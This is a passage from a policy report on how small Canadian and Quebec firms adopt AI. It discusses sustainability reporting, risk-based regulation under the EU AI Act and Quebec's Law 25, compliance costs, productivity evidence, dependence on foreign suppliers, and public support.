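| Worker privacy | Protection of personal information | What data the system uses about each worker, and for how long |
| Productivity and inclusiveness across companies and value chains | Working conditions, applied to suppliers | The software supplier's labour standards, and who benefits from the savings |

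The fourth row shows why the existing indicators may not be enough. Suppose half of the chain's employees are women. Before it introduced the AI, women worked an average of 24 hours a week and men 25. A year later, women work 20 hours and men still work 25. The workforce is still half female, so an indicator that counts employees by gender shows no change, even though the gap in hours has grown from 4% to 20%.

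The chain should report that gap and try to explain it. Perhaps the AI gives more hours to people who accept late shifts at short notice, and more women turn these down because they have to look after children. But some women may have asked for fewer hours, so the chain would also need to compare the hours people wanted with the hours they got. If the AI is the cause, the chain could stop it counting refused shifts against people and report the gap again six months later.

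### Empty reports and firms that do not report

Researchers at the University of Maribor in Slovenia studied 20 corporate reports for *Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (2026). They found that companies increasingly mentioned AI risks, but often without depth or a standard format, and disclosed little about how they governed AI internally. The restaurant chain could likewise write that it "uses AI responsibly" without disclosing the 20% gap.

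Hubert and colleagues' proposal would help with the lack of a standard format. They want France and Canada to set up a neutral, science-led forum to develop indicators for the Pledge and coordinate advice to the bodies that write sustainability standards. Common indicators would make it easier to compare companies and notice what one had left out. But the Pledge indicators would be voluntary, so the companies with the worst results could choose not to publish them. Outside checks would make the figures more credible, and the Pledge mentions audits and certification. UNI Global Union, an international union federation, welcomed the Pledge as a complement to regulation, not a replacement.

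The other problem is that sustainability reporting is designed mainly for large companies and their investors. Forty countries are moving towards the disclosure standards of the International Sustainability Standards Board, according to the Global Accounting Alliance's *Fueling Canada's Competitiveness* (2026), but a small firm such as a family restaurant has no public shareholders to report to. The pressure to report has eased even for listed companies in Canada, where regulators had paused their work on climate disclosure by October 2025, according to CIRI's *New Developments in Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Disclosure for Companies* (2025).

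Hubert and colleagues argue that better reporting can improve firms' access to capital and to markets for their products and services. For a small firm, access to markets is probably more important. A large customer that has signed the Pledge might ask its suppliers how they use AI, since the sixth commitment extends to business partners. A caterer that already tracks its employees' hours could answer without producing a full sustainability report.

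Very small firms would also have to protect their employees' privacy. In a café that employs one man and three women, publishing average hours by gender would reveal the man's exact hours. The owner could instead discuss the figures with the staff and tell customers only what the AI does and who can overrule it.

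## What governments should regulate and support

Self-regulation works poorly where customers cannot detect a harmful practice, so the law has to impose some controls. It is hard to restrain a bank that uses AI to refuse loans without burdening a bakery that uses it to draft a newsletter. *Réglementer l'intelligence artificielle sur la base des risques* (de Marcellis-Warin, Marty and Warin, 2025) discusses risk-based regulation as an answer. CIRANO's *Thierry Warin, Frédéric Marty and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin publish an article* (2025) summarizes their proposal as requirements proportionate to each application's risk.

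### Sorting uses of AI by risk

The three economists assess the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. *Règlement IA* (2026), a chart from CNIL, France's data protection authority, shows four of the risk levels the EU set in the Act. The right column of this table adds illustrative cases from small firms.

| Risk level | What the law does | Illustrative case |
|---|---|---|
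| Unacceptable | Bans the use | A sales program that exploits the confusion of elderly customers |
| High | Imposes enhanced requirements | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Transparency | Requires disclosure | A chatbot that answers customers |
| Minimal | Adds little or nothing | A forecast of how many loaves to bake |

The economic case for this sorting is that checks cost money, so they should go where they prevent the most harm. The ethical case concerns accountability, fairness and what the public will accept. A job applicant did not choose the software that ranked her and cannot inspect it, so the employer owes her more than it owes a customer who gets a bad bread forecast.

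De Marcellis-Warin and her co-authors also hypothesize that the precautionary principle, which supports acting against grave harm before the evidence is complete, is crucial for catastrophic risks. They hypothesize too that rules must stay flexible and combine preventive controls with penalties after a system causes harm.

Penalties alone can fail when a firm causes more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a start-up with $200,000 in assets sells recruitment software that wrongly rejects thousands of people and costs them $2 million in lost wages. A court cannot recover more than the start-up has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives its owner too little reason to test the software. When the harm is small, as when a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, an apology or a refund afterwards is enough.

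Risk-based law is hard to apply to general-purpose tools. A shop might use a chatbot to write advertisements and later use the same one to rank job applications. It has then moved from a low-risk use to a high-risk one without buying anything new, and the owner may not notice. The EU deals with part of this problem by placing separate duties on the companies that make general-purpose models.

Precaution is also hard to combine with sorting by risk. Regulators can rank recruitment software because they know how hiring discrimination happens, but they cannot confidently rank a danger nobody has yet observed. That is a good reason to keep the categories easy to revise, although small firms would have to learn the changes each time.

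### What compliance costs a small firm

Two hypothetical firms, one with C$1 million in annual revenue and one with C$100 million, each spend C$50,000 on legal advice, documentation and testing to comply with an AI law. That is 5% of the small firm's revenue and 0.05% of the large one's. If both normally keep 8% of revenue as profit, compliance takes 62.5% of the small firm's profit and about 0.6% of the large firm's.

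Risk-based rules would spare most small firms this expense. Suppose that five of 100 firms of the smaller size use software to screen job applicants and must comply in full, at C$50,000 each. The other 95 have only minimal-risk uses and spend C$500 each to confirm it. The total cost is C$297,500, compared with C$5 million if all 100 had to comply in full.

The five firms with high-risk uses still pay 5% of their revenue. They should not be exempt just because they are small, since unfair software hurts an applicant as much at a 20-person company as at a bank. It would be better for the software supplier to do most of the work once. If it spends C$50,000 on testing and documentation and has 200 clients, the cost is C$250 per client. Each client would then only need to check how it uses the product.

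Heavy rules can also protect the biggest AI companies from competition. In *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, Marty and Warin (2025) cite Abbott and Marar's warning that large firms absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups. Marty and Warin take the warning seriously but think regulators who wait for proof of harm may act too late to restore competition.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act to reduce compliance costs, particularly for SMEs, as Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025) describes.

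### The law in Canada and Quebec

Canada's federal government proposed its own risk-based law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have set requirements for "high-impact" systems and left much of the detail to later regulations. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Over the next year and a half, the government appointed the country's first AI minister, consulted the public and published a strategy instead of reviving the bill. Firms still have to follow general laws on privacy, competition, consumer protection and discrimination when they use AI.

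Frédéric Gonzalo, a consultant who trains small organizations in digital marketing and AI, told a parliamentary committee that regulatory uncertainty paralyzes small firms. According to the Chambre des communes' *Témoignages* (2025), the French transcript of the December 3 hearing, he said that SMEs have no legal teams and do not always understand what the rules allow. He asked for strict rules for systems that affect society, simple rules for everyday uses, and short visual guides on consent and on limiting the data a firm collects.

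Gonzalo has long experience with such firms, but he presented no figures, and "paralysis" is too strong a word for the whole economy, since the share of Canadian businesses using AI tripled between 2024 and 2026 without a federal AI act. Uncertainty may still hold back careful owners more than careless ones, which would be a bad way to select who adopts AI. The short guides he requested would cost little and wouldn't require new legislation.

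Quebec firms already have specific duties. Law 25, which reformed the province's privacy legislation, has covered automated decisions since September 2023. It applies to businesses of every size when they use personal information to make a decision entirely by automated means. The business must:

1. Tell the person, no later than when it announces the decision, that a machine made it.
2. On request, explain what personal information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision.
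3. Let the person correct that information.
4. Give the person a chance to make their case to an employee who can review the decision.

A furniture store might use software to decide which customers may pay in instalments. The four duties all apply if the software refuses someone with no employee involved, but they do not apply if an employee considers the application and makes the decision. It is less clear whether they apply when an employee approves every recommendation without reading it, so a store should not rely on that approval to avoid them.

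These duties apply to automated decisions regardless of how much harm the decision could do. An automatic refusal of a $20 discount triggers the same duties as an automatic refusal of a mortgage. Law 25 therefore distinguishes less finely between levels of harm than the approach de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues discuss, but it is easier for a small firm to apply, because the owner needs to ask only whether the system uses personal information and whether a person really decides.

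Law 25 also requires a privacy assessment before a business sends personal information outside Quebec. A shop that pastes its customer list into a foreign chatbot without one could break the law, even if it doesn't automate any decision. The assessment can be shorter when the information is less sensitive. The easiest precaution is to remove names and contact details before pasting the list.

### Warin's plan for a data economy

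Regulation can make AI safer, but it does little to help firms that lack usable data. Warin addressed this lack of data in his 2023 submission to Quebec's finance ministry. The province wanted to bring its real GDP per person to within 10% of Ontario's by 2026 and to match it by 2036. The ministry calculated that this required growth 0.8% a year faster than Ontario's, which compounds to about 11% over 13 years. It expected 80% of the increase in Quebec's GDP per person to come from productivity.

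Warin's answer was a "data economy", in which firms and public bodies systematically use data in their decisions. He distinguished this from digitizing existing procedures. A shop that scans its paper invoices has digitized them, but it joins the data economy only when it uses them to decide what to stock.

Warin bases his case for public money on the difference between private and social returns. Suppose a farm cooperative could build a forecasting tool for $100,000 that would bring it $80,000 and neighbouring farms another $150,000. The cooperative would lose money by building it, even though the total benefit is $230,000, so a subsidy makes sense. Warin argues that innovations with large social returns, including AI and data science, are among the most profitable for society.

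He asks the government to:

- teach data science from an early age and retrain workers who want data skills;
- invest in data centres and reliable internet across the province;
- open public data to businesses, with standards for its quality;
- develop partnerships between the public and private sectors;
- regulate confidentiality and security;
- create financial incentives, such as investment funds for data-science start-ups;
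- help traditional industries change their business models through workshops and training;
- align economic policy with major partners, especially the United States.

The submission sets no budgets or targets for these measures and gives little evidence on why Quebec's productivity is low. Start-up funds help companies that build data products, while workshops and open data are more useful to a bakery or a machine shop. If the aim is to change how ordinary firms do business, workshops and open data should get more of the money.

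In 2023, Warin hoped Quebec could benefit from US spending on infrastructure, clean energy and computer chips, and he described almost no tangible barriers between the two economies. The US tariffs of 2025 weakened that premise and made aligning with the United States harder to recommend.

Another problem with using AI to catch up with Ontario is that Ontario can use it too. Statistics Canada cites an estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points a year to Canadian labour productivity growth over the next decade. If both provinces gained a full point, both would be richer but the gap would remain. To close it, Quebec would have to adopt AI faster or use it better than Ontario.

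### Whether AI makes firms more productive

Warin's premise is that firms benefit from AI when they also change how they use data. A study by Li and Liu, which Statistics Canada summarized in April 2026, partly tests this premise. Li and Liu linked surveys of firms' technology to administrative business records. They used the 2019 and 2021 surveys to identify which firms had adopted AI, then compared the labour productivity of adopters and non-adopters in three steps.

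| What the comparison accounts for | How much more productive AI adopters were |
|---|---|
| Industry, size, age, capital, ownership and trade | 16.8% |
| The same, plus productivity before adoption | 10.2% |
| The same, plus research, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and technology training | 5.1%, not statistically significant |

The first figure shrinks by about two-fifths once the comparison accounts for how productive the firms were before they had AI. Firms that were already successful were more likely to adopt it, perhaps because they had more money or better managers.

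Much of the rest disappears in the third step. If a manufacturer trains its staff, moves its records to the cloud and starts using AI in the same year, and its output per worker rises, comparing it with a firm that did none of these things cannot show that AI was responsible. The study also found no significant relationship between AI adoption and short-term productivity growth.

This fits Warin's view that buying AI is only a first step. The link between data analytics and AI adoption fits that view too. Firms that used data analytics were 15 percentage points more likely to adopt AI than firms that did not, compared with differences of 8.1 points for robotics and 3 points for technology training. But a firm may start analyzing its data because it plans to use AI, or an ambitious manager may introduce both. The result does not show that teaching a firm data analytics would lead it to adopt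 AI, let alone make it more productive.

The study also does not show that AI has no effect. A 5.1% gain would be valuable, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether it is real. If AI led some firms to invest in training and cloud services, the third step would also understate AI's benefit. The adoption data predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the tools most small firms now use. Wyonch notes that technologies with many uses often take decades to produce measurable gains across an economy, and that early adopters typically see modest improvements while they invest in data and skills.

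AI adoption by itself is probably a poor goal for governments. Ottawa could reach its target of 60% adoption by 2034 through subscriptions that barely change what firms produce. Tracking hours saved, errors avoided or sales per employee among the firms that receive support would make more sense.

### What it means to rent AI from foreign suppliers

Even a firm that uses AI well usually depends on somebody else's model. Marty and Warin argue that the decisive advantages in generative AI are data and computing power. Training a leading model has a very high fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little. This favours a few large companies. They cite estimates of about US$5 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 and US$40 million to US$100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

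Computing power is also geographically concentrated. Marty and Warin cite research by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu that found only 33 countries had data centres with specialized AI chips, and 24 could train full-scale models. Canada was among the smaller hubs. A data centre in Canada would not make the country self-sufficient, because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the advanced ones.

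The strongest counterexample is DeepSeek, which reported training a competitive model for about US$6 million. Marty and Warin mistakenly call this Chinese company fictitious, but they reasonably argue that because DeepSeek published its model for others to use, large companies could copy its methods and combine them with their greater computing power. For a small firm that only wants to use AI, the release of such models matters more than which company leads in developing them, because the firm can have a capable model without depending on a single supplier.

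Marty and Warin worry that a few suppliers could eventually charge high prices to customers who cannot easily leave. So far the cost of using AI has fallen quickly, and a sudden loss of service may be the more serious risk. Suppose an accounting office pays $30 a month per employee for an AI service, or $3,600 a year for its ten employees. If the price doubles, it pays another $3,600 a year. If the service disappears for two weeks in tax season and each employee needs five extra hours a week, the office loses 100 hours, worth $6,000 at $60 an hour.

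Marty and Warin suggest that countries unable to build their own leading models use several foreign suppliers, negotiate guarantees of continued service and keep smaller models as backups. Much of this advice also works for this office, which could save its instructions and records in ordinary files and test a second AI tool on a few old tax returns before the busy season.

Governments can make it easier to switch suppliers by requiring suppliers to let customers move their data and connect competing services. Marty and Warin discuss this approach, which the economist Jean Tirole favours over heavier regulation. The EU already imposes some of these requirements. Such requirements would help small firms more directly than a national supercomputer would.

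Canada has less freedom to impose other conditions. Vass Bednar, who heads the Canadian Shield Institute for Public Policy, spoke to the same committee as Gonzalo. She said the digital chapter of Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico prevents the country from requiring companies to store data in Canada or from auditing their algorithms.

### Where public support should go

Obvia made a broader set of proposals to the federal government in October 2025 in *Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, signed by Saba and Langlois (2025) rather than Warin. Like Warin's 2023 paper, the submission treats training as central. It adds that people need basic digital skills before they can learn to use AI well, which matches what Warin and his co-authors concluded from job advertisements.

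Warin differs from Saba and Langlois mainly in his goal. He starts from productivity, although he also wants growth to be fair and sustainable. Saba and Langlois give equal weight to the quality of work, culture, democratic participation and the environment. For example, Warin wants more data centres, while they want Ottawa to measure and reduce AI's environmental impact. On regulation, Saba and Langlois are close to de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues in favouring a mix of laws and voluntary measures that depends on how automated a system is and how widely it affects people.

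Saba and Langlois list practical barriers for SMEs, including legal uncertainty, cost, old computer systems and not knowing which tools are relevant. Their seven recommendations are less practical, because several call for more research of the kind Obvia does and none sets out a specific program to help a small firm choose or install a tool.

Government spending has leaned towards building AI. In its 2024 budget, the federal government announced a C$2.4 billion package, including C$2 billion for computing power, C$200 million for regional agencies to support AI start-ups and adoption, and C$100 million for a National Research Council program that helps SMEs build and deploy AI. According to Arts Incubator's *Canada is a global leader in building AI*, the federal strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, puts the number of Canadian firms developing AI at more than 3,500. Canada has over a million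 businesses, so these firms are a small share of the total.

Quebec's support is similarly divided. Its tax credit for e-business pays part of the salaries of technology companies and, since 2026, has required them to make significant use of AI in their work. Its investment and innovation credit covers part of the cost of manufacturing equipment, computer hardware and management software. The second credit is closer to what an ordinary manufacturer needs, but neither credit pays for the weeks an owner might spend cleaning up records or deciding whether AI is useful.

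Governments could use Warin's distinction between private and social returns to help decide what to fund. A chatbot subscription mostly benefits the firm that buys it and is cheap enough not to need a subsidy. A shared data platform for farmers, a public guide to Law 25 or an independent test of scheduling software could help thousands of firms, but no single small firm would pay for it.

Governments could also find out whether their support works. If 2,000 eligible firms apply for help and there is money for 1,000, officials could choose the recipients by lottery. Comparing the two groups' productivity two years later would give better evidence of cause and effect than comparing firms that chose AI with firms that did not. Statistics Canada already links surveys to business records, so much of the data would be available without sending owners another form.
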